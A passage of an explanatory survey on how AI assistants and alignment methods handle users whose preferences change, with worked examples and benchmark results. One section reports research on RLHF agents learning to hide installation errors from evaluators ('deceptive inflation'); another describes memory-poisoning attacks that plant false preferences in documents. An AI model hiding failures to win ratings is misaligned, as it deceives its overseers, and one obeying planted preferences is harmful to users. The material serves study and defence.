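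In practice, researchers rule out most planners at the start, and sometimes this works very well. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that learned drivers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. Assuming that drivers choose fairly sensible routes probably does little harm. The same assumption is riskier with Alice's midnight orders, because the assistant needs to find out whether she is choosing sensibly.

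### People who are still learning their own tastes

Alice's choices may also change because she is discovering what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a row of slot machines whose payouts represent how much a person enjoys each option. In each round, the person picks a machine. The assistant sees the pick and may pull a different machine instead. Only the person sees the resulting payout.

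The experiments used four machines, 50 rounds and five simulated learners, each with a different way of learning. Four of the five did worse with an assistant that assumed they already knew their tastes and occasionally slipped than with no assistant. In a separate test, an observer that made the same assumption watched five choices and, for three of the five learners, ended with a worse estimate of the payouts than it started with. A learner's errors reinforce themselves. Someone who is lucky early with a mediocre machine keeps choosing it, and if the assistant copies her most frequent choice, neither of them discovers a better one.

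Assistants trained with the correct model of the learner improved the results of all four learners that had room to improve. When the assistant moved first in each round, it tended to try options on the person's behalf, watch what she picked, and then stay with her apparent favourite. Learners that did better alone were not always easier to help. For example, a learner that stays with an option after a win and switches at random after a loss performs poorly alone, but with help it came close to the best possible result, because the assistant could tell from each pick whether the previous payout had been good.

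The payouts in these experiments never changed, although the choices did. An agent that models how preferences drift, but not how people learn what they like, could mistake Alice's trying out of options for a series of new preferences. The reverse mistake, taking a real change in preference for trying out options, is also possible. The learners were simple programs, so the experiments don't show which model would suit real people.

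### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

People also often see only part of what an agent does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when evaluators have this limited view. In the paper's example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages, while the evaluator reads only the log. If the evaluator seldom suspects that a clean log hides a failed installation, clean logs get good ratings and the agent learns to hide errors.

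Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the agent earns better ratings by making people overestimate its work. The opposite fault is overjustification, where the agent does worse work to stop people underestimating it, for instance by filling the log with details that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues prove that if training produces a policy that looks better than an optimal policy but is actually worse, it must have at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what people see.

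Knowing exactly what evaluators see and believe solves only part of the problem. When two outcomes look identical to an evaluator, we can learn only an average of their values from the ratings, however many we collect. In four tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck.

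They also assume that the evaluator's reward function stays fixed. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) covers the complementary case, in which feedback depends on the person's internal state, which the agent can't see. When both problems are present, better ratings from Alice could mean that her tastes have moved towards what the assistant orders, that she is in a good mood, or that the assistant has become better at hiding its mistakes.

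### When to ask

An assistance game is a formal model in which a person and an agent share one reward function but only the person knows it. The agent has to learn it from her behaviour, so it has its own reason to consult her. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a version where the agent can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who may approve its plan or switch it off. If she never makes mistakes and consulting her doesn't reduce the reward, deferring is always at least as good as the alternatives. If she sometimes makes mistakes, an agent that is certain of her preferences never defers, because it expects that her input could only make its decision worse.

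That result holds even when the agent's certainty is misplaced, which makes assuming q = 0 more dangerous. Under that assumption, the agent's calculated uncertainty shrinks towards zero with every order, so it would eventually stop deferring to Alice, even if her preferences had changed. Allowing for drift preserves some uncertainty. In 1,000 games simulated by Benavoli and colleagues, an agent that kept only a single best estimate never deferred.

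Answering questions takes time and patience, so an agent also has to decide when to ask. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), the agent asks only if the expected value of acting on the answer, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the value of acting now.

In the burger example, suppose the right dinner is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0. After one burger, the assistant that assumes a 5% rate puts the chance that Alice has changed at 32%, so it can expect 6.8 points if it refuses the order. If it asks first and the answer is certain to be true, it will get 10 points, so the answer is worth 3.2. If answers, like orders, are right only 90% of the time, it can expect 9 points after asking, and the answer is worth 2.2.

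| Assumed chance of change | Burgers ordered | Belief in a change | Worth of a certain answer | Worth of a 90% reliable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 32% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 2 | 83% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 1 | 8% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1% | 2 | 48% | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Suppose answers are 90% reliable and each question subtracts 2 points. The assistant that assumes 5% would ask about the first burger. If it hadn't, it would deliver the second without asking. The assistant that assumes 1% would refuse the first burger without asking and ask about the second. Asking about the first would be worthless because even if Alice said that she had changed, the assistant's belief that she had would rise only to 45%, too low to change its decision. The table also assumes that her answer is independent evidence. If the craving that produced the order also produces the answer, the assistant learns less by asking.

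This rule differs from the common approach of asking whatever reduces uncertainty most, which can lead to questions that make no difference to the task. In a household planning test with simulated users, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent satisfied 56–59% of preferences while asking roughly a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, the agent often calculated no benefit from asking beforehand. For Alice, that would favour choosing the side dish without asking first, but asking first about peanuts. In both this method and *Value of Information* (2026), however, the calculation depends on how accurately a language model estimates the likelihood of each intention and simulates the user's possible replies.

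Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat the user's intention as fixed during a conversation. Over longer periods, the best rate of asking depends on how much people change. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) considers an agent that loses a point for every question it asks about preferences that never change. Its losses grow in proportion to time if it keeps asking at regular intervals, because it keeps losing points for answers it no longer needs, and also if it asks only at the start, because it may have settled on the wrong option. The paper's preferred method weighs the expected loss from each action against what the agent would learn from it, and its losses grow more slowly. When preferences drift, however, old answers go out of date, so it may be worth asking regularly for as long as the agent is in use.

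### What the agent needs before it starts

All these methods require four things that the designer has to supply or get from other data:

- A set of possible preferences. If Alice has become a vegetarian and no preference state in the model covers that, the agent will settle on whichever wrong state fits her orders best.
- A drift model, which covers how often preferences change, whether they can change back, and what makes them change. In *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026), the latest exchange can itself affect how a hidden state moves. Applied to Alice, this would mean that the assistant's own words could be one cause of the change it is trying to detect.
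- A model of how choices express preferences. It has to allow for noise, bias, mistaken beliefs, learning, and whatever the person couldn't see.
- A starting belief. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) takes it from data on a whole population, which show which preferences tend to go together. One answer from a new user then also changes the agent's predictions about questions it hasn't asked.

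An agent can use experience to correct a poor starting belief, provided that belief didn't rule out the truth, and it can use long records to improve its estimate of drift. Its model of how choices express preferences is much harder to correct, because the agent needs that model to interpret any evidence that might show it's wrong.

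## How well current agents follow changing requests

Assistants built on language models usually reread the conversation, perhaps along with notes from earlier ones, rather than calculate beliefs with a formula, so researchers have to test how well they notice a change. The tests cover three situations. Alice may change a request partway through a conversation, replacing pizza with soup. Her taste may change for good, so that notes her assistant made in spring are wrong by autumn. Or she may wait until late in the conversation to mention something that was true all along, such as her peanut allergy. An agent could do well in one situation and badly in the others.

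Most of the models in these tests are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026, so the best current agents would probably score higher.

### Changes within a conversation

The newest study, *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models on 490 simulated conversations. Kimi-K3 passed the most, 59.6%, and Qwen3.6-27B the fewest, 42.9%. All nine passed at least 87% of the conversations that mainly required them to keep track of updated details, but the average pass rate was only about 25% on two other types. In one type, for example, a beginner with a spreadsheet for tracking stock keeps asking for more features, including barcode scanning and demand forecasting, and then wants a schedule for building it all in a couple of months. The model should say that this isn't feasible. In the other type, the user moves on to practical details even though facts that came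 up earlier in the conversation undermine the original plan.

Both types test whether an agent departs from the latest request when it should. An assistant that always gave priority to Alice's newest message could handle every update correctly and still help her with a plan that no longer made sense. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the paper appears to list as "OAI-5.5", passed 96% of the detail-tracking conversations but only 12% of those with an undermined plan. Many failures disappeared when the experimenters put the same facts and the final question into a single prompt, so the models could often solve the problem but failed to do so over a full conversation.

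*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that users replace or withdraw. The researchers turned 125 tasks with gradable answers, including programming, maths and database queries, into conversations where a simulated user suggests other values before settling on the right one, and adds constraints, then drops them. They used only constraints that would change the grade if a model still obeyed them after they were dropped. Eight models fully solved 58–64% of the tasks when they received the final request directly, but only 18–26% in the hardest conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59% to 18%. The starting figures are low partly because 42 of the tasks allow partial marks but count as solved only with full marks.

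Conversation length explains little of this fall. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for a long conversation without changes, and 0.469 for an equally long one with changes. Continuing to follow old requests doesn't fully explain the fall either, since the agents often correctly left withdrawn goals out of their answers. In tasks that required software tools, a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong field, as if Alice had asked for a new delivery time and the assistant had changed the time of her doctor's appointment.

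### Building a conversation backwards from its answer

In July 2026, Tack and colleagues published a test based on the three kinds of change they distinguish: the user reveals a detail, revises a detail or switches to another task. They start from a problem with a known answer and construct the conversation backwards:

1. A language model splits the problem into a task and its details.
2. It invents wrong values for some details, which the user will later correct, and earlier tasks that share some details with the real one.
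3. A program spreads this material over several turns, so that each wrong value comes before its correction and the user fully specifies each task before leaving it.
4. By the last turn, the user has asked for everything in the original problem, so the original answer can be used to grade the agent.

One of the original problems is to name an ancient village in a historic landmark near Santa Fe that dates back to 1350. In a conversation built from it, the user might first ask how long the landmark's trail is, then ask for the village's name, giving the date as 1400 before correcting it to 1350.

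The main test includes each kind of change twice, so a conversation has up to seven turns, counting the opening message. Tack and colleagues used 200 maths word problems from GSM8K, 100 database questions from BIRD-SQL, 100 research questions from BrowseComp+ and 50 software faults from SWE-Bench Verified. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers on the original one-turn problems, then the percentage when the requests change during the conversation.

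| Model | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
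| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

Every model lost at least 15 points on the easy maths problems, but the software results are much more mixed. GPT 5.5 lost only six points there, or three faults out of 50, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost none. Agents such as GPT 5.1 scored zero after using up their allowance of 100 tool calls per turn. They used fewer than four of those calls to edit or run code and the rest to look through files, so the zeros don't mean that these models misunderstood every user. Tack and colleagues had doubled the allowance for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which reached the limit more readily, so DeepSeek's steady score isn't directly comparable with the zeros.

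Some kinds of change are also harder to follow than others. On the maths problems, GPT 5.5 scored 96% when the user only revealed details, 97% when she only revised them, and 87.5% when she only switched tasks. Revising a detail is the closest of these to changing a preference, since a user can switch tasks without changing her mind about anything. GPT 5.5 therefore follows a change of mind better than the fall from 99% to 80.5% suggests, at least when the user announces it clearly. Zhang and colleagues found much larger losses from revisions and withdrawals, but their hardest conversations could include up to five discarded values for each part of the request and up to five dropped constraints.

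Tack and colleagues also tested whether the length of the conversation alone lowered accuracy. GPT 5.1 solved 87% of the maths problems after four turns with three changes, and 87.5% when the conversation also included three repeated messages. It solved 82% after seven turns with six changes.

### What recovers the lost performance

Reminding the model what the user now wants can recover some of the lost accuracy. On the database questions, task switches lowered GPT 5.5's accuracy from 80% to 65%, and restating the complete, correct request at every turn raised it to 75%. Telling the model to list the relevant conditions before answering also helped. More reasoning time made little difference to GPT 5.1. Training looks promising, as fewer than 50 training steps on maths conversations with changing requests improved the small model Qwen3-4B from 64% to 76% on such conversations without making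 it worse at one-turn problems.

Zhang and colleagues tested a separate model that keeps a list of the user's current requirements and deletes withdrawn items and any conclusions that depended on them. It raised the average score of Qwen3.5-122B from 0.367 to 0.467, whereas two standard ways of condensing the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392. But when they gave simpler recaps as much computing, they couldn't show that the list was better. In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues tested state-tracking cues, summaries and self-correction. Each helped some models, but none raised the overall pass rate by more than 0.6%.

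When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct final list, the score rose to 0.549, still far below the 0.778 for a single message. Inferring the user's current preference is therefore not enough, because old text can still influence a model that has inferred it correctly. Alice's assistant might correctly infer that she now wants a burger and still choose the restaurant it found when she wanted a salad. Starting a new conversation with only the current request would avoid this, provided someone can state that request correctly.

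### Changes that last for months

An agent that serves someone for months can't fit every conversation in its context window, so it depends on a memory. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such memories capture how people want to be helped, for example whether the assistant should ask before sending a message. Four simulated users, based on characters from two television comedies, each went through 99 sessions over four simulated months. Each user had 14 preferences at work and 14 in private life, and five of these 28 changed after something went wrong, such as a message going out too early. The users never stated their preferences and showed them only through their reactions.

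Agents using any of three memory systems that search for relevant past material were no better at choosing the right setting than agents with no memory. Agents using a system that keeps notes in files did better, but they applied preferences in the wrong contexts. Even with the right preference available, the agents had trouble overriding their default behavior.

An agent that readily updates its memory of a user's preferences is also easy to trick into storing false ones. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) tested agents that read both messages from the user and documents in which an attacker may have planted a false preference. A memory that favours recent statements followed 85.7% of genuine updates, but 51.6% of attacks on it succeeded. A memory that filters statements by their source followed 74.1% of genuine updates, and 20% of attacks succeeded. The paper's own system, which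 weighs each claim against the user's history and asks when it is unsure, followed 83.5% of genuine updates. It let through 11.5% of attacks, or 24.7% when attackers adapted to it.

They also prove a limit on simpler rules that use only an update's timing and source. If an attacker can imitate both perfectly, the share of genuine updates such a rule rejects and the share of fake ones it accepts add up to at least 100%. A rule that accepts 80% of Alice's real changes would then accept at least 80% of the fake ones.

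*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (February 2026) offers a simpler method and the clearest test of how an agent handles a complete change in a user's taste. The agent keeps short notes about each user. If a request is ambiguous and no note settles it, the agent asks before acting. If it then makes a mistake, the user corrects it, and the agent rewrites the most similar note or adds a new one.

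The test has four phases. The agent first learns simulated users' preferences from feedback, then handles new requests without feedback. The experimenters then replace each user's preferences. For example, one user who wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wants an energy drink. The agent learns again from feedback and is tested once more without it. A household-robot version of the test has 40 users, and a shopping version has 20. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the table shows its success rates in the two phases without feedback.

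| Agent | Robot, old preferences | Robot, new preferences | Shopping, old preferences | Shopping, new preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the robot test, the agent that only asked beforehand ended up doing worse than an agent with no memory. It rarely asked questions because it already had notes, even though they were out of date. False certainty creates the same danger in assistance games. Corrections solved most of the problem, and adding questions gained only half a point after the change, well within the margin of error. The shopping results are harder to interpret because all three agents with a memory did better after the change than before it.

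The paper proves that learning from corrections limits an agent's mistakes when a user's preferences switch at most K times and her requests are otherwise unambiguous. An agent that updates after its first mistake following each switch makes at most K mistakes, however long it works for her, while one that ignores corrections can keep making mistakes in a fixed share of its tasks. The proof assumes that every correction is true and identifies the right action. A real correction might come from a passing mood, in which case the agent would be wrong to rewrite the note at once.

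### Details that come out late

Two other studies concern fixed goals that the agent doesn't know at first. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, describe a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to use her credit card at the end of the month, but it immediately pays from her current account and overdraws it. They created 500 planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, based on this kind of misunderstanding. Each puzzle gives the model some of a person's goals and a plan she thinks will work, and the model has to name the goals she left out.

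No model asked a question until the researchers told it to. Asking then helped a lot in some puzzles. Gemma-4-26B found all the hidden goals, without adding false ones, in 18% of the block-stacking puzzles before asking and 55% afterwards. But in planetary rover puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate fell from 56% to 52%. Across all five types of puzzle, the share of Qwen's answers that included invented goals rose from 11% to 36%. A language model played the person answering the questions. It sometimes gave false information, and it often simply listed the person's goals, so some of the improvement shows only that the models could copy an answer.

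*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, which first appeared in August 2025, describes an agent that infers goals from ordinary conversation. After each exchange, a language model proposes sets of goals the user might have and drops unlikely ones. In one version, it also compares pairs of sets and awards two points for each clear win or loss. With α as a set's win points plus one and β as its loss points plus one, the agent estimates how plausible the set is as

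$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

It acts on a set only if this figure is at least 0.85 and the uncertainty around it is small enough. With no losses, three clear wins give 7/8 (0.875), which meets the threshold, while two give only 5/6 (0.83).

On 30 multiple-choice questions, this ranking was right every time if the correct goal was among the candidates. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, accuracy dropped to 33%, slightly below the 37% it got by answering directly. In simulated shopping, robot and coding tasks, at least one version of the method matched or beat agents that had only the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. The framework allows goals to change, but each simulated user in the experiments had a fixed profile. For example, a shopper with a nut allergy had it from the start, whether or not she had mentioned it.

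### How much simulated users can show

Simulated users make these tests possible because the experimenters know what each user wants at every moment. But simulated users also make the task unusually clear. In most of Tack and colleagues' conversations, a program writes the user's messages, introduces revisions with phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that", and makes only one kind of change at a time. Real people may change two things at once, forget what they said, or not notice that their taste has changed. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) is closer to real use because it tests agents under miscommunication as well as changing intentions. It describes clarification under these conditions as a relatively new setting.

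An agent that misses a clearly announced change may well miss a vague one too. But a real user might notice the mistake and correct it, which a fixed script doesn't allow. In *TurnFlow*, the simulated user reacts to the agent. Chen, Li and colleagues took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, and gave the model that had failed the user's messages from the other model's conversation. It then passed 45.8% of those scenarios. When models instead received the user's messages from their own earlier conversations, only 3.6% of results changed. A score from a fixed script therefore depends partly on which conversation the script came from.

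Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of their simulated users' messages and found that 96% expressed the intended change faithfully. This shows that the simulated users followed their script, but it doesn't show that real people would behave the same way. Hossain and colleagues collected the histories of 40 people who used an assistant for two to three weeks, and labelled the preferences the assistant had extracted. But replaying these histories can't show how those people would have responded to a different assistant.

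The simulations are good evidence that models lose accuracy when requests change, and they let researchers compare remedies under the same conditions. They don't measure how often this loss occurs in everyday use, which is why Chen, Li and colleagues describe theirs as a stress test. They also provide little evidence about slow change. In most of these tests, the new preference arrives in a single message or between two sessions, but Alice might gradually lose interest in salads over a year without ever saying so.

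## Retraining a model as preferences change

An assistant's notes can record that Alice no longer wants it to refuse her orders, but they don't change the standards the underlying model learned in training. The developer changes those by retraining the model on a sequence of preference datasets, D₁, D₂ and so on, each from a later period than the one before. Each round of training starts from the model the previous round produced.

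Most methods minimise some version of this loss:

$$L_t(\phi) = L_{\text{fit}}(\phi; D_t) + \lambda \, L_{\text{keep}}(\phi; \pi_{t-1}, M)$$

φ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The first term is small when the model favours the responses people preferred in the latest dataset. The second grows as the model's behaviour becomes less like that of the earlier model, πₜ₋₁, and λ sets how much this difference counts. M is an optional memory of examples from earlier datasets, which the developer mixes into the new training.

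The first term often comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but scores a response by how much training has raised its probability.

### What a penalty against forgetting preserves

Without the second term, a model that learns to refuse fewer burgers may also stop asking about peanuts. But the penalty protects dropped preferences along with current ones. Suppose the old model refuses 90% of fast-food orders from customers who once asked for a ban, and people now want it to refuse only 20%. If both terms measure the mismatch with cross-entropy, a standard choice, the loss is smallest when the refusal rate is

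$$\frac{0.2 + 0.9\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the model refuses 55% of the orders, which suits neither period. With λ = 0.1, it refuses 26%, but the question about peanuts also has very little protection. The developer needs a different λ for each behaviour, but the new comparisons may not mention peanuts.

Chen and colleagues similarly argue in their survey that continual alignment has to give different weights to competing preferences from different periods. In *Bring Your Own Knowledge*, Wang, Stoll and colleagues (2025) list a lack of precise control among the weaknesses of continual learning. One alternative they describe is model editing, which changes a model's responses to chosen inputs while trying to preserve its responses to unrelated inputs. Researchers have used it to make models less toxic, but it slightly reduced the models' general abilities. Wang and colleagues call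 continual preference alignment underexplored and describe only two methods, CPPO and COPR.

### Two early methods

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, use the COVID-19 pandemic as their example. Government policy and public attitudes changed between the first outbreak and herd immunity, and they want an AI agent to keep up with such changes. Their method modifies PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, by adding a penalty for each response x:

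$$\left(\log P_\phi(x) - \log P_{t-1}(x)\right)^2$$

The penalty is zero when the new model is as likely as the old one to produce a given response. Each response also gets a learning weight and a retention weight, which depend on its probability and its score from the current reward model. Both weights are higher for probable responses that score well, and lower for improbable responses that score badly, because those are likely to be noise. If a response is probable but scores badly, or improbable but scores well, its learning weight is higher and its retention weight is lower.

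Zhang and colleagues aim to maximise reward on all the preferences learned so far. Although the current reward model does the scoring, their method isn't designed to drop behaviour that people no longer like. They assume that this model scores responses to old prompts about the same as the previous one did, which means that nobody has changed their mind about those responses.

Their test used human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The first round covered posts about relationships, and the second covered other subjects, such as books, travel and cooking. After the first round, the reward model picked the preferred summary in 74.4% of the relationship comparisons. After the second, this fell to 69.7%, or to 72.0% when the researchers protected the parameters that had mattered most in the first round. Protection barely affected accuracy on the new subjects. They report that CPPO also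 did better than ordinary retraining with PPO. But only the subject of the posts changed between rounds. The test did not cover cases like the pandemic example, where the preferred answer to the same question changes over time.

Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *COPR*, avoid reinforcement learning. They turn people's ranking of several responses into evenly spaced scores A(x, y), then calculate how probable the new model should make each response y to prompt x:

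$$P^*_t(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\, e^{A(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training moves the model towards these target probabilities. The developer also keeps 1% of the earlier data and uses a penalty to hold the model close to the targets for those older prompts. A later version, *COPR* (2024), treats preserving old preferences as a constraint on training.

Even the new targets carry old preferences forward, because the formula starts from the previous model's probabilities. With two responses, the scores are +0.5 and −0.5. If the previous model found both equally likely and β is 1, the preferred response gets a target of 73%. If the previous model gave the preferred response 10%, its target is 23%, so even perfect training would leave the model favouring the response that people now reject. A smaller β allows a larger change from the previous model. With β = 0.1, the target in the second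 case rises from 23% to over 99.9%.

In the main test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model learned to answer questions, summarise Reddit posts and write positive film reviews. COPR ended with an average score of 0.863 out of 1, and its scores on the earlier tasks rose by an average of 0.006. DPO with the same 1% memory ended at 0.848, and its scores on those tasks fell by 0.026. A version of COPR that drew its scores from a bell curve lost 0.021 on them, about as much as several older methods.

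COPR can also rank new responses itself, which reduces the need for human labels. In one test, replacing the human labels in the second of three datasets with the model's own rankings slightly raised the final average, from 0.897 to 0.902. But these rankings are based on what the model learned from earlier human judgements, so they don't reflect any later changes in people's preferences.

### Lifelong alignment

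*LifeAlign*, in the proceedings of the 2026 AAAI conference, argues that the tests of CPPO and COPR had too few tasks to capture real shifts in values. Its objective adds up the model's performance on every preference it has learned so far, so old preferences never expire. Its loss for each comparison is

$$-(1 - \sigma(r))^2 \log \sigma(r) $$

where r is the margin by which training has moved the model towards the preferred response, and σ(r) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a lead of r points. The logarithm is the ordinary DPO loss, and the squared factor reduces the pressure on comparisons that the model already gets right. That factor is 0.91 when r = −3, 0.25 when r = 0, and only 0.002 when r = 3.

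If customers reverse a preference, the new comparisons start with a low margin and get a lot of weight, which helps the model change. But after each round, 20% of the data goes into a memory that the next round reuses. As the model learns the new preference, it starts to get the old comparisons in memory wrong, so their weight rises and they pull the model back toward the old preference. They leave the memory only when it is full and they are the oldest examples in it.

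A second step edits the parameter changes from the latest round. It removes small components as noise, then halves whatever lies along the directions of earlier updates, because the method treats overlap as a sign of conflict. It leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose an earlier round moved the model one unit towards refusing fast food, and the new round moves it one unit back. The new change lies entirely along the earlier direction, so the method halves it, and half of the dropped preference remains.

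The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B on six datasets in turn, covering helpfulness, harmlessness, instruction following and truthfulness. A DeepSeek model graded the responses out of 100.

| Method | Average score at the end | Change on earlier datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prompts (L2P) | 34.0 | +3.3 |
| CPPO | 46.1 | −10.2 |
| Memory of old examples only | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
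| Training on all six datasets at once | 57.0 | – |

L2P, in the first row, lost nothing on earlier datasets but had the lowest final score, so measuring forgetting isn't enough. The second step of LifeAlign contributed most of its resistance to forgetting. With neither step, scores on earlier datasets fell by 7.0 points. The new loss alone reduced the fall to 4.5 points, and the second step alone reduced it to almost zero. With a Mistral model, the full method still lost 1.7 points on earlier datasets.

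The six datasets cover different qualities that people can want at the same time, and none records people changing their minds. Training on one quality can still weaken another. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with DPO on pairs of qualities, one quality after the other. They measured the share of comparisons in which training had moved the model towards the preferred response, so 50% means no overall effect. Helpfulness reached 66.1%, then fell to 55.4% after training on harmlessness. In the opposite order, harmlessness fell only from 67.0% to 61.4%. In another dataset, where harmlessness gave a much stronger training signal, harmlessness stayed at about 96%. That is good for safety, but a preference that survives later training so well might also be hard to remove if people dropped it.

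Training on the second objective mostly moved the parameters in directions unrelated to the first, but the model still forgot some of what it had learned. This is a problem for LifeAlign's second step, which treats changes in unrelated directions as safe. Bhandari and colleagues call their evidence suggestive because they measured only a small set of added parameters.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

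Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, take the opposite approach and reduce the influence of old comparisons. They let the reward function depend on the date and multiply each comparison's DPO loss by

$$\gamma^{\,T - t - 1}$$

where T is the present, t is the time of the comparison, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison made ten steps before the newest counts 60% as much, and one made fifty steps before counts 8% as much. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. The discount does the same job as the assumed drift rate in the earlier example of Alice's spending.

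Their guarantee needs a limit on drift. If φ*ₜ is the set of parameters that best fits people's preferences at time t, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \phi^*_{t+1} - \phi^*_t \rVert \le B_T$$

where B_T is a number that the developer knows in advance. Preferences may use up this budget gradually or all at once. The recommended discount is

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}$$

where d is the number of parameters in the simplified model they analyse. With d = 8 and T = 100, a drift budget of 2 gives γ = 0.95 and a budget of 8 gives γ = 0.9.

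They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the reward lost by using the trained model in place of the best one grows no faster than

$$d \, B_T^{1/2} \, n^{-1/4}$$

where n is the number of comparisons. For a fixed drift budget, halving this limit takes 16 times as many comparisons. But the proof assumes a roughly constant number of comparisons per period, so collecting more of them takes more time, during which people may change further. If they change at a steady rate, B_T grows in proportion to n and the limit rises. The guarantee improves with more data only if total drift grows more slowly than the square root of n.

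Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 with simulated drift. In one experiment, survey opinions moved over 100 steps from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method identified the currently preferred response more than 60% of the time, compared with around 55% for ordinary methods. When preferences changed suddenly and late, the gap reached 20 points. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped. When preferences stayed the same, discounting did not hurt performance. For some experiments, they calculated γ from the date of the change, which a real developer may not know. But in a simpler simulation, any γ from 0.5 to 0.9 gave similar final accuracy, so a rough guess may be good enough.

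Discounting ratings by age has the opposite problem to a penalty against forgetting, because it also weakens preferences that still hold. Five-year-old ratings that favour asking about peanuts lose weight as quickly as equally old ratings that favour refusing burgers.

### What the developer has to know

A company could combine the two approaches by protecting the peanut question and discounting old ratings of refusals. Someone would first have to decide which old behaviour must stay. That decision can't come from any of these losses, because an old rating looks the same whether people still hold the preference or have dropped it.

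The methods also require each comparison to be labeled by period. CPPO, COPR and LifeAlign receive their data already divided into tasks, and the method from Son and colleagues needs a date for every comparison. If a company pools several years of undated ratings, a change of mind looks like disagreement between raters.

Each dataset also has to represent what people currently prefer. Suppose 10% of customers dislike the refusals and are ten times as likely as the others to send feedback. They would supply 53% of it, so a model trained on that feedback might stop refusing even though the other 90% were content. Son and colleagues count a change in who gives feedback as a cause of drift. Treating it as drift makes sense if the new raters resemble the people who will use the model. Otherwise, the company is fitting its model to a change in its sample.

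### Nine centuries of values

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study how the values of whole societies change. They worry that AI systems trained on today's values will reinforce those values and lock them in, holding back moral progress of the kind that ended slavery. They collected 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022 and trained two language models, one small and one large, for each century from the 13th to the 21st. These models stand in for the people of each period. The researchers use each model's answers to 5,104 questions to describe its values with 19 numbers, which lets them measure how similar any two models are.

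The framework has three tasks:

- Follow: the AI receives preferences from each century in turn and has to match that century's values.
- Predict: the AI receives the same information but scores more for coming close to the values of later centuries.
- Coevolve: the experimenters also train the stand-in people on the AI's outputs, then measure how close these people come to the values of later centuries.

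Qiu and colleagues compared two approaches. One retrains the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive, and the other extends the recent trend and trains the AI on the forecast. The table gives the better result for each approach, with forecasts made two centuries ahead. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Retraining, DPO | Forecasting, DPO | Retraining, RLHF | Forecasting, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
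| Follow | 7.0 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Predict | 31.7 | 30.1 | 23.3 | 29.5 |
| Coevolve | 36.7 | 39.0 | 38.6 | Failed |

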